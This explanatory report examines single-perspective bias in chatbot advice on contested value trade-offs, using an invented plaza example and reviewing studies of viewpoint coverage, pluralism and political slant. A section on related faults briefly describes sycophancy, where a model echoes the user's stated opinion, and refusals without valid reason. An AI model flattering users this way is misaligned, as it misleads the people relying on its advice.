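# Single-perspective bias in chatbot advice on contested value trade-offs

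## What happens when someone asks a chatbot to choose between values

Single-perspective bias is a chatbot's tendency to answer a question that divides reasonable people as though only one viewpoint, or only one affected party, mattered. The chatbots are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask them whether to change jobs, where to live and how to vote. Many of these questions have no single correct answer, because the options serve different values and often benefit different people.

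Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, give an example from local government. A small city could close two downtown blocks to cars and make them a pedestrian plaza, and someone asks a chatbot whether the council should approve. Pedestrians would gain the space. Merchants whose customers drive in might lose trade, and residents would lose street parking. Delivery drivers and disabled visitors need to reach the curb, and emergency crews would have to change their routes. According to Cooper and Velásquez, a leading model with the instruction to think step by step typically picks a side within a few sentences, forecasts the outcome with confidence and rarely names any of these people. The following answer is an invented illustration of that pattern, although two of its forecasts come from their paper:

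> Yes, the council should approve the plaza. Pedestrian streets bring more people past shop windows, and the extra foot traffic will help the businesses on both blocks. Deliveries will move to side streets, and drivers will find other places to park. The plaza will also give residents a place to meet. The council should set an opening date and publicize it.

A fuller answer, also invented for illustration, might read:

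> It depends on how much the council is willing to ask of people who rely on the curb. Pedestrians would gain space, and cafés that depend on passers-by would probably gain customers. A pharmacy or furniture shop whose customers drive in could lose some. Residents would lose parking near their doors. Delivery drivers would need a loading window, and visitors who cannot walk far would need a drop-off point close to the shops. The fire department should drive the new route before anything permanent goes in. Nobody knows yet how trade would change. A three-month trial would measure that, but it would not settle whether a pleasanter downtown is worth a harder trip for a disabled visitor. People could reasonably reject the plan if they put access first, or back it if they put public space first. I lean towards a trial with a loading window and reserved drop-off spaces, after the council has talked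 to disabled residents.

Both answers end in a verdict, or recommended course of action, but they reach it differently. The first predicts that the shops will gain customers and the deliveries will simply move. If so, the plaza leaves nobody worse off and the council has no trade-off to weigh. The answer therefore never argues that public space matters more than access to the curb. Cooper and Velásquez, who went on to test four models for this fault on 100 everyday dilemmas, argue that such reasoning falls short of what the decision calls for, but not that the answer is necessarily wrong. The fuller answer, however, takes far longer to read.

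### Trade-offs, stakeholders and two kinds of disagreement

A value trade-off is a choice in which serving one value, such as safety, means giving up some of another, such as freedom or income. In the plaza example, public space conflicts with access, and perhaps with some merchants' livelihoods. Private decisions involve trade-offs too. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,728 two-option dilemmas that people had posted to four advice forums on Reddit. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, and two of them checked 800 of the labels and jointly accepted 92 percent. The most frequent clash was between stability and growth on the career forum, and between security and connection on the friendship forum. GPT-4o labeled one woman's choice between moving to a city and staying in a small town as fulfillment against stability.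 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels simplify, because one option can serve several values. A job in a new city, for example, may bring both growth and a safer income.

The woman deciding about the city may have a partner or aging parents. They are stakeholders in her decision, meaning people or groups whose interests it affects, whether or not they take part in the conversation, and usually they do not. A chatbot gets its description of the situation from one person, who may leave others out through haste or self-interest, or because that person has never thought about their difficulties. The council member who types in the plaza question might own a café on one of the two blocks, while the wheelchair user who shops there on Saturdays has no chance to add anything.

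Some of the disagreement over the plaza is about facts. Merchants may expect sales to fall while the planning office expects them to rise, and a trial closure could show who is right. Suppose everyone accepts the results of the trial: sales are up by 5 percent, ambulances take 20 seconds longer to reach the neighborhood, and a few disabled regulars have stopped coming. The council could still split over whether to keep the plaza. More measurement would not end that split, because the members now disagree about how much each result matters. Cooper and Velásquez make the general point that no experiment can falsify a moral claim the way one can falsify a scientific hypothesis. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it at least partly because they weigh values differently.

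Most real disputes involve both facts and values, so a chatbot can make two kinds of mistake. It can present a disagreement over values as though evidence had settled it, as the first plaza answer does. It can also present a factual question as a matter of opinion, for example by listing viewpoints on whether a fire engine fits through the side street.

Philosophers have long argued over whether conflicts of this sort are really between separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines moral value pluralism as the view that there are many different moral values. The opposing view, monism, recognizes only one, such as well-being, so every trade-off is a question of how to get the most of it. Some philosophers add that certain values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable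 Values* connects with moral dilemmas and the foundations of liberalism. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) explains that pluralism, unlike relativism, puts rational constraints on what can count as a moral value, so a council that takes pluralism seriously need not give weight to a resident who wants disabled people kept out of sight. Pluralism also allows for well-reasoned decisions. Weinstock accepts that it may imply real moral dilemmas but denies that they seriously threaten practical reason. The case for a fuller answer does not depend on pluralism, because a monist who cares only about well-being still has to ask whose well-being the plaza would raise or lower.

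### How a chatbot arrives at one reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write what the model learns as

$$P(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{tokens}_{\leq t}, \theta)$$

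which reads as the probability of the next token, given all the tokens before it and the model's weights θ. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A reply therefore depends on the weights, on the text in front of the model and on the procedure for picking tokens.

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor adviser. It might follow the plaza question with three more questions, or with something like a newspaper column. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they will prefer. They can also come from written principles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal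 guidance* (2026) describes how the company used such principles in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic created artificial scenarios in which people wanted relationship advice and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the responses followed the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. With either method, the weights already reflect somebody's idea of a good answer when a council member asks a question.

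The software does not always pick the most probable token. It usually draws at random in line with the probabilities, so the same question can lead to different replies on different days. Each reply is one sample from the many that the model could have produced. A setting known as temperature controls how much the samples vary. If $p_i$ is the model's original probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws that token with probability

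$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plaza answer depends on one word, and that the model gives "approve" a probability of 70 percent and "reject" 30 percent. At temperature 1, those probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5, they become about 84 and 16 percent, and at 2, about 60 and 40 percent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "approve" approaches 100 percent. Real answers depend on many word choices, but temperature has the same kind of effect on them.

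A user who asks once sees one reply and cannot tell whether the next would agree. Researchers who want to measure the spread have to ask repeatedly. Cooper and Velásquez did this at temperature 1, drawing 5 or 20 replies, depending on the model, for each dilemma under each prompt. Chen and colleagues instead set the temperature to 0 to get stable outputs, and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash return only the option they chose. That method finds a model's most probable choice, but it would record the 70-to-30 model above as always choosing the plaza. Even at temperature 0, about 7.5 percent of the choices changed when Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options.

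Raising the sampling temperature does not make any single answer more complete. Twenty samples might include fourteen short arguments for the plaza and six against it, none of which mention the fire department.

### How many people ask

Anthropic's study gives the most direct recent count of requests for personal advice. The company randomly sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6 percent of these (37,657), people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27 percent of the requests, work and careers for 26 percent, relationships for 12 percent and personal finance for 11 percent. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not representative of the public.

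The 6 percent also does not measure how many requests involved value trade-offs. Some of the requests it includes, such as those about medication doses, may depend mostly on facts. But Anthropic left out questions that sought opinions in general terms, which would probably exclude the plaza question and most questions about public policy.

Figures for ChatGPT are larger but less specific. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarizes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, classed 49 percent of messages as "asking", as opposed to "doing" or "expressing", and concluded that people value the chatbot most as an advisor. But "asking" also covers plain requests for information. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the research paper behind that summary (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of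 conversations. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that asking was still the largest category outside work. If one in a hundred of those users ever brought it a contested personal choice, that would be over ten million people.

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of 5,119 US adults used chatbots. Twenty percent of all the adults used them for medical advice, and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* presents a May 2026 survey with more detail on the 27 percent of US adult internet users who have social or emotional exchanges with chatbots. Of these users, 67 percent had sought advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 41 percent had explored major financial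 questions, and 39 percent had explored their career or education. Thirty-one percent had used a chatbot to think through major family matters, such as whether to have children or where to live, and 11 percent to explore how to vote. The last two figures equal about 8 and 3 percent of all adult internet users, and these are minimums because people outside the group may ask the same things.

Many of these decisions affect people other than the user. In a separate report on outside research, Anthropic (2026) says that Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of them. The lab defined these tasks as work that affects others or is hard to undo. People handed them over most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Anthropic's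 own study found that 22 percent of people seeking personal guidance mentioned also consulting family, friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it, but some told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so the chatbot's reply may be the only advice they get.

Readers may also find it hard to notice what a reply leaves out. Bertina and Shakeri describe an experiment by Howe and colleagues in which participants compared newspaper columnists' advice on 50 personal dilemmas with advice from ChatGPT (Bertina and Shakeri do not say which version). Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced and more complete, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. The ratings measure only how balanced and complete the advice seemed to them. A reader who has never thought about the delivery drivers,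 for example, will not notice that an answer about the plaza omits them.

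## What makes an answer single-perspective

People who complain that a chatbot gave them only one side can mean several things. The reply may have ended in one recommendation, left out a viewpoint, or never mentioned someone the decision would hurt. They may also have found that their neighbors all got the same advice they did. Each complaint needs its own test, and a model can pass one while failing another.

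### Four properties and how to observe them

A single verdict is the easiest property to check because the tester only has to count recommendations. "Approve the plaza" is one recommendation. "Approve it if public space matters most to you, and reject it if access does" contains two, each with a condition. A plain list of arguments contains none.

Omitted viewpoints take more work, because somebody first has to establish which viewpoints exist. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did so by asking people. Their 1,208 US participants wrote short opinions on questions such as gun control and voted on one another's statements. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. Participants also rated replies from eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on how well each reply represented their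 own perspective. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. Viewpoint coverage is the share of viewpoints that one answer covers:

$$\text{coverage}(M, x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|} \sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

Here $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable viewpoints on question $x$, and $M(x)$ is the model's answer. The term inside the sum equals 1 if the answer covers the viewpoint and 0 if it doesn't. The gun-control question produced six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33.

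The grading rules in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) accept an answer that includes two or more mainstream viewpoints, on the grounds that answers have limited length. An answer fails a separate check on stance if it goes along with a leading question or pushes one set of values in an aggressive tone, however many viewpoints it mentions.

Cooper and Velásquez had a language model count the distinct parties affected by the decision in each piece of reasoning, to detect any that were omitted. A count of one or zero is stakeholder collapse. In one of their dilemmas, a project manager's crucial team member falls seriously ill. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano reasoned step by step, the only party counted was the sick colleague. When the prompt told it to list stakeholders, the count rose to six, including the rest of the team and the customers.

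This test is easy to pass. An answer about the plaza would pass if it mentioned only shoppers and café owners and left out disabled visitors and ambulance crews. A stricter tester would list the affected parties before reading the answer, then check for each one. Even then, an answer could pass by mentioning the delivery drivers briefly and ignoring what happens to them.

A single answer can't show whether a model keeps giving the same verdict, so the tester has to ask the same question many times in fresh conversations and record how often each verdict comes up. Small samples can mislead, because a model that recommends the plaza 90 percent of the time will still recommend it every time in about 12 percent of 20-conversation tests ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Repeated verdicts matter because so many people ask. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) notes that Claude talks with so many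 people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

The table applies the four tests to invented responses to the plaza question.

| What the model does | Single verdict | Omitted viewpoints | Omitted parties | Repeated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out every view and everyone affected, then recommends approval on some days and rejection on others | Yes | No | No | No |
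| Goes through everyone affected, but considers only what each would gain or lose in money, and recommends nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sets out the case for public space, for access and for leaving the street alone as matters of principle, without mentioning anyone who uses it, and recommends nothing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sets out every view and everyone affected, then recommends approval every time | Yes | No | No | Yes |

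The last row has two "yes" entries because a model has to recommend something before it can repeat the recommendation. The features are therefore not fully independent. A single verdict can occur without repetition, but repetition requires a verdict, though not an omission.

An answer to a contested question is single-perspective if it represents only one of several viewpoints or considers only one of several affected parties, whether or not it recommends anything. Many answers cover more than that but are still incomplete.

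The definition needs an exception for users who ask for one side. If a council member asks for a speech in favor of the plaza, a speech that favors it is not biased. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out standards of political neutrality that senior experts wrote, treats carrying out such a request faithfully as neutral and refusing to argue the requested side as a failure of neutrality.

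### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the research on this subject uses terms from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with a question close to the plaza case, whether the city should expand car-free streets. In this hypothetical, 50 percent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access.

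An answer has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. In the example, one reply would contain all three positions. Formally, $M(x) = W(x)$, so coverage is 1.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a stated perspective. If a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should explain that priority and follow it coherently. Changing the reply when the instruction changes is not enough, because the change may rest on a stereotype.

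Distributional pluralism is the property of a model whose answers, over many askings, divide as a given population divides. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in the reference group $g$ who give it. Over 100 askings, about 50 replies would favor broad expansion, 30 would favor exemptions and 20 would favor the streets as they are.

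Overton pluralism addresses omitted viewpoints. Distributional pluralism is relevant to the repeated verdict, but a model can repeat itself and still match the population. If nearly everyone in a town wants the plaza, a model that nearly always recommends it matches the town's views. Steerable pluralism corresponds to none of the four properties, because it concerns how a model responds when a user asks for a particular perspective. A steerable model might argue any side well on request and still give the same one-sided answer to everyone who doesn't ask.

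None of the three kinds of pluralism accounts for affected people whom an answer leaves out. An Overton window contains opinions, and people can have a stake in a decision even if their opinions aren't in it. For example, a survey of a city's residents would miss delivery drivers who work there but live elsewhere. Distributional pluralism also allows a single verdict, because each reply can take one position.

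Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. Replies that each present all three positions on car-free streets will hardly differ from one another, whereas replies split 50, 30 and 20 among the positions will each leave out two. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a shift from the second pattern toward the first in real models. The paper re-examines earlier findings that post-training makes a model's answers less varied, and attributes most of the apparent loss to two changes. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer answers that combine what the original model would have spread over several.

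Matching a population also requires choosing which population to match. Wu and Bodhwani show with a small calculation how an overall match can hide errors. To apply this to the plaza, suppose that half of a town's residents mostly walk and half mostly drive, and that 80 percent of the walkers and 20 percent of the drivers want the plaza. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still correctly put overall support at 50 percent, but its estimate for each group would be off by 60 percentage points.

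### What counts as a reasonable answer

Viewpoint coverage depends on which viewpoints count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They call an answer correct only if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They also allow for further restrictions imposed from above, for example for safety.

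The definition does not specify how large a swath has to be, which population to ask or who may set the restrictions. For example, the view that no gain in public space can justify making a disabled visitor's trip harder may not qualify on support if 3 percent of residents hold it. It cannot qualify on evidence either, because it is a claim about what matters more. In a poll of disabled residents alone, the same view might have a majority. The definition can also be too broad. Since either condition is enough, a popular belief can qualify even when the evidence for it is poor. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a badly drawn window can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

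Some of this vagueness dates back to the political philosopher John Rawls. As Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Rawls held that a free society will always contain conflicting but reasonable views, and he deliberately left "reasonable" open to interpretation.

Researchers have to decide which viewpoints to count, and they do so differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted six viewpoints on gun control, including a mixed position that only about 5 percent of participants held. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 political issues, including gun control, and divided people on each issue into two sides based on their reply to one survey question. An answer that presents the case for stricter gun laws and the case against could look complete by the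 second study's standard but incomplete by the first's.

### Faults that resemble it

An answer has political slant when readers see it as leaning towards one political side. An answer about the plaza can leave out disabled visitors without favoring any party. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that an answer on a party-political question can also avoid slant by offering one centrist view and omitting the rest. In their comparison, readers tended to judge models with wider coverage as more slanted.

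Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, so the user's opinion determines which perspective the answer takes. A tester can detect it by asking a question twice, with and without stating the user's opinion. A model with no information about the user can still give a one-sided answer, but sycophancy and one-sidedness often occur together. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that coverage of perspectives falls once a model is told what the user believes.

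OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores several of these faults separately, with GPT-5 thinking as the grader and five scales. "Asymmetric coverage", which means emphasizing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate, comes closest to omitted viewpoints. The other four scales measure whether the model presents political opinions as its own, amplifies the user's stance, uses language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, or refuses without a valid reason.

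Overconfidence about facts is a different failing. An answer that says the plaza will raise sales, when nobody knows whether it will, is overconfident. An answer could carefully qualify every sales forecast and still consider only sales. Cooper and Velásquez measure overconfidence separately from the number of parties, by counting the doubts and unknowns stated in the reasoning. They use the term "uncertainty suppression" when that count is zero.

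A refusal presents no viewpoints, so it is not single-perspective. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which the model says something related without answering. Their example is a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. Refusals and avoidance can both seem fair, and Stray and colleagues note that a refusal may have no slant. But Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side.

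Hedging that would fit other topics equally well contains no viewpoints on the one being discussed. "There are important considerations on both sides, and the right choice depends on the community's priorities" is as true of a stadium or a school closure as it is of the plaza. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. Hedging can also disguise a one-sided answer, as when a reply calls the issue complex and then argues only for the plaza. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* therefore requires that talk of nuance be backed by content that really is complex.

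### Hard cases

The fuller plaza answer in the previous section is not single-perspective, because it described the competing views and the people affected before leaning towards a trial. A coverage test could still mark it down. A resident who opposes any closure might read the last sentence, feel that the answer had gone the other way and give it a 2 out of 5. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to separate whether an answer includes a view from whether the whole answer agrees with it. The researchers rewrote an automated judge's instructions so that it would credit an answer for including a user's viewpoint even if the answer as a whole did not side with that user. They treat the rewritten test as an adjustment to the original, not a replacement. The lean towards a trial would probably fail the neutrality standards in *Distilling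 Expert Judgment at Scale*, which require an answer to a "should" question to be balanced and avoid steering. However, whether a chatbot should recommend anything in such cases is a separate question from whether it has left anyone out.

Conversely, a list of pros and cons can argue in both directions and still be single-perspective because it omits viewpoints. Suppose a chatbot lists more foot traffic, higher rents and more sales tax in favor of the plaza, and construction costs, lost parking fees and lost trade from drivers against it. Every entry is about money, so the list leaves out the concerns of a resident who cares whether a wheelchair user can reach the pharmacy. Writing down the value behind each entry would reveal this gap, but counting the parties affected would not, because the list covers shopkeepers, landlords, drivers and the city treasury. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give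 a similar example from climate policy, where a model may emphasize economic efficiency and omit arguments about justice.

An answer that lists ten viewpoints without weighing them may pass every test for omissions, if all ten are distinct. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion, so a tester should merge duplicates before counting. For example, "It would be nicer to walk there" and "it would make a pleasant public space" are probably one viewpoint. If ten remain, the answer is pluralistic but may be of little use to a council that has to vote. Such answers can have faults other than single-perspective bias. Fisher and colleagues warn that they can overload readers, include irrelevant material just to secure coverage, and make weak positions look as credible as strong ones.

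One correct answer is enough when the facts would end the disagreement, even if the question sounds like a conflict of values. For example, a resident might ask whether it would be unfair to disabled visitors to replace their parking with a plaza. If the two blocks are already a no-stopping zone with no disabled parking, the plaza takes no parking away, and the chatbot should say so before it discusses fairness. Stray and colleagues make the same distinction when they choose their issues. They include whether to favor carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing.

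The test for omitted parties is hard to apply to private choices. Someone who lives alone and has savings to spare may ask whether to spend a free month learning to paint or to sail. The reasoning might name only that person, which Cooper and Velásquez would code as stakeholder collapse, even though it leaves nobody out. The label fits only when the decision affects more people than the reasoning names, but many choices that look private do affect others. If the person would be sailing alone offshore, for example, their parents and a rescue crew have a stake in the decision.

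Even a private choice can involve competing values, such as safety and adventure, and an answer that assumed everyone prefers safety would be single-perspective. Other people's preferences matter much less here than they did for the plaza. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make choices within their own purview, including risky ones, while leaving it free to express concern. A fair answer would describe the benefits and drawbacks of each option, then reason from how much weight this person gives them. This requires a model that can reason faithfully from a stated set of priorities, so steerable pluralism fits better than a reply that reflects the split in public opinion.

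## How many viewpoints one answer covers

In OvertonBench, a test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, members of the public supply the viewpoints and judge how well an answer covers them. If researchers wrote the list themselves, they might leave out the same people's views that are missing from the chatbot's answer.

### From votes to viewpoints

OvertonBench has 60 questions. Fifteen concern US politics, including gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. They come from Model Slant, an earlier study of the political lean readers see in chatbots' answers. The researchers tried all 30 of that study's questions on 100 people, then dropped those on which people nearly all agreed, were mostly neutral, or showed very little interest. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of questions from people in many countries. Some of these resemble requests for personal advice, such as whether to leave a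 job with a poor work-life balance or whether children should look after their parents in old age.

Each of the 1,208 US participants worked on three questions, and about 60 people worked on each question. For every question, participants wrote their view in 75 to 300 characters, rated how well each of the eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least 10 statements by other people. The answers appeared in random order, and the ratings ran from 1 (not at all represented) to 5 (fully represented).

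The earliest participants had no statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. They used statements from the trial for the political questions and had a language model write statements for the PRISM questions.

Software identifies the viewpoints by grouping participants who voted similarly. It records each person's votes as numbers, with 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for neutral, and compares two people only on statements that both voted on. The method comes from Pol.is, a platform that finds opinion groups in large online discussions. For each question, the software tries many settings and keeps the grouping with the clearest separation. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, from 3 on transgender rights to 19 on firing government workers, and the PRISM questions averaged 7.1.

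Participants approved 85 percent of statements by others in their own group, but also 49 percent of statements by people outside it, so many of the groups overlap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the software may be separating similar viewpoints that differ in nuance.

With the cutoff of 4 described earlier, each answer gets a coverage score, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. This treats a group of 2 people and a group of 40 as equally important. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to its support:

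$$\text{coverage}_w(M, x) = \sum_{y \in W(x)} s_y \, \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

Here $s_y$ is the share of participants who hold viewpoint $y$, and the shares add up to 1. If every viewpoint has the same share, $1/|W(x)|$, this reduces to the unweighted formula.

On gun control, about 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent accepted some regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights. Four other groups made up the remaining third or so. An answer that covers only the first two viewpoints scores 0.33 if all six count equally and about 0.66 if they are weighted by group size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this answer as hypothetical, but OpenAI's o4-mini received the same scores. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

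### How eight models scored

All eight models date from early 2025 or before. The table gives their scores, statistically adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The last two columns are unweighted.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
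| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The eight models average 0.39 without weights and 0.48 with them. All eight scored above 0.169, the score a model would get by covering exactly one viewpoint on every question. An average question has seven or eight viewpoints, so a score of 0.39 means that roughly three groups felt represented and four or five did not.

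A baseline model that covered only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, and only slightly. The other seven represented fewer participants than the baseline would have.

Consulting several chatbots would give users more viewpoints, but not all of them. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, or 0.768 with weights. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were therefore missing from all eight models' answers.

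The models' ranking matters less than the general level of their scores. On the unweighted score for all 60 questions, only Gemma 3-27B differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain. The ranking also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on PRISM. Either model's developer could accurately call it the most pluralistic of the eight by reporting only the set on which it came first.

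Every model scored lower on the political questions than on the PRISM questions, with an average of 0.28 against 0.43. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of viewpoints on political questions. That can only be part of the reason, because the correlation between the number of viewpoints and coverage was weak across all 60 questions (−0.17).

The averages also hide some answers that meet this report's definition of single-perspective. On a question about carbon emissions, participants fell into four groups. The answer from o4-mini covered only the view in favor of regulation, which 80 percent of participants held. Llama 4 Maverick's answer covered only a view that stressed balance with the economy, which 5 percent held. Both answers scored 0.25 unweighted, but when weighted by group size they scored 0.80 and 0.05.

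### Feeling represented and being mentioned

It is likely that the seven models mentioned stricter laws when they discussed gun control, but that supporters of those laws did not feel the answers represented them. A supporter might read the argument for stricter laws, think it weaker than the argument for gun rights, and give the answer a 3. If most of the group did the same, the viewpoint would count as missing.

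In an appendix, the paper's first author recounts that the team originally wanted to detect viewpoints in the text itself, using software that checks whether one passage implies another. The software failed on long answers and on sentences that made several claims. The team then decided to ask people whether they felt represented instead.

Each measure suits a different purpose. A council member who wants to know what opponents of the plaza will say needs an answer that mentions their reasons, even if the opponents would have put them better. Someone worried about whether drivers will trust the chatbot learns more from the drivers' own ratings. The score of 0.39 measures how well represented readers felt, and it probably understates how many viewpoints the answers mentioned. It could also overstate that number if friendly but vague language makes readers feel represented. Poole-Dayan and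 colleagues leave the effects of hedging and length to future work.

The cutoff of 4 is also a choice. When the researchers repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 3.6 upwards, the top three models stayed the same, although the order of the others changed somewhat. This supports the ranking more than it supports the figure of 0.39, because lowering the cutoff can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged.

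Another problem is that the unweighted score counts a very small group as much as a large one. On diversity programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one viewpoint out of four, for a score of 0.25. Its weighted score was 0.017, which with about 60 participants means that only one person held that viewpoint. That person's rating of 4 or 5 counted as much as an average of 4 across dozens of people would have. This may be why most models easily beat the one-viewpoint baseline but fell short of the largest-viewpoint baseline. The weighted score is safer to use when a question has many tiny groups, although it gives a model almost no credit for including a minority.

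Finally, OvertonBench's viewpoints all come from people living in the United States, although the PRISM questions they answered come from many countries. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that a model may discuss free speech in terms of US law and neglect other democratic traditions. Their US participants would be unlikely to notice this omission.

### Scores for later models

Paying a thousand people to read each new model's answers is slow and expensive, so the researchers also tested an automated judge. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then had it predict the missing rating. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

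The paper reports that the judge has a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This overstates how well the judge matches human ratings, because the researchers replaced the ratings of only one model at a time with predictions before comparing the rankings. The other seven models kept their human ratings in every comparison. Ranking all eight models by the judge's predicted scores, which the paper also lists, gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and the participants ranked second to last. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

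Using that judge, Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored three models from the second half of 2025 on the 15 political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the eleven models. The older o4-mini still scored highest, at 0.362. An error as large as the one for Claude (0.103) could move GPT-5.1 from third place to near the bottom, so the order of the newer models is uncertain. Still, none of the three came close to full coverage, and the scores don't suggest that newer models cover many more viewpoints than older ones.

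### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Because 15 of the questions came from Model Slant, the researchers could check whether models that readers consider neutral also cover more viewpoints. In the Model Slant study, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean, though Democrats saw a smaller one.

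A single answer can be both slanted and incomplete. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty, on the grounds that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had prompted to be neutral generated strong arguments for both sides.

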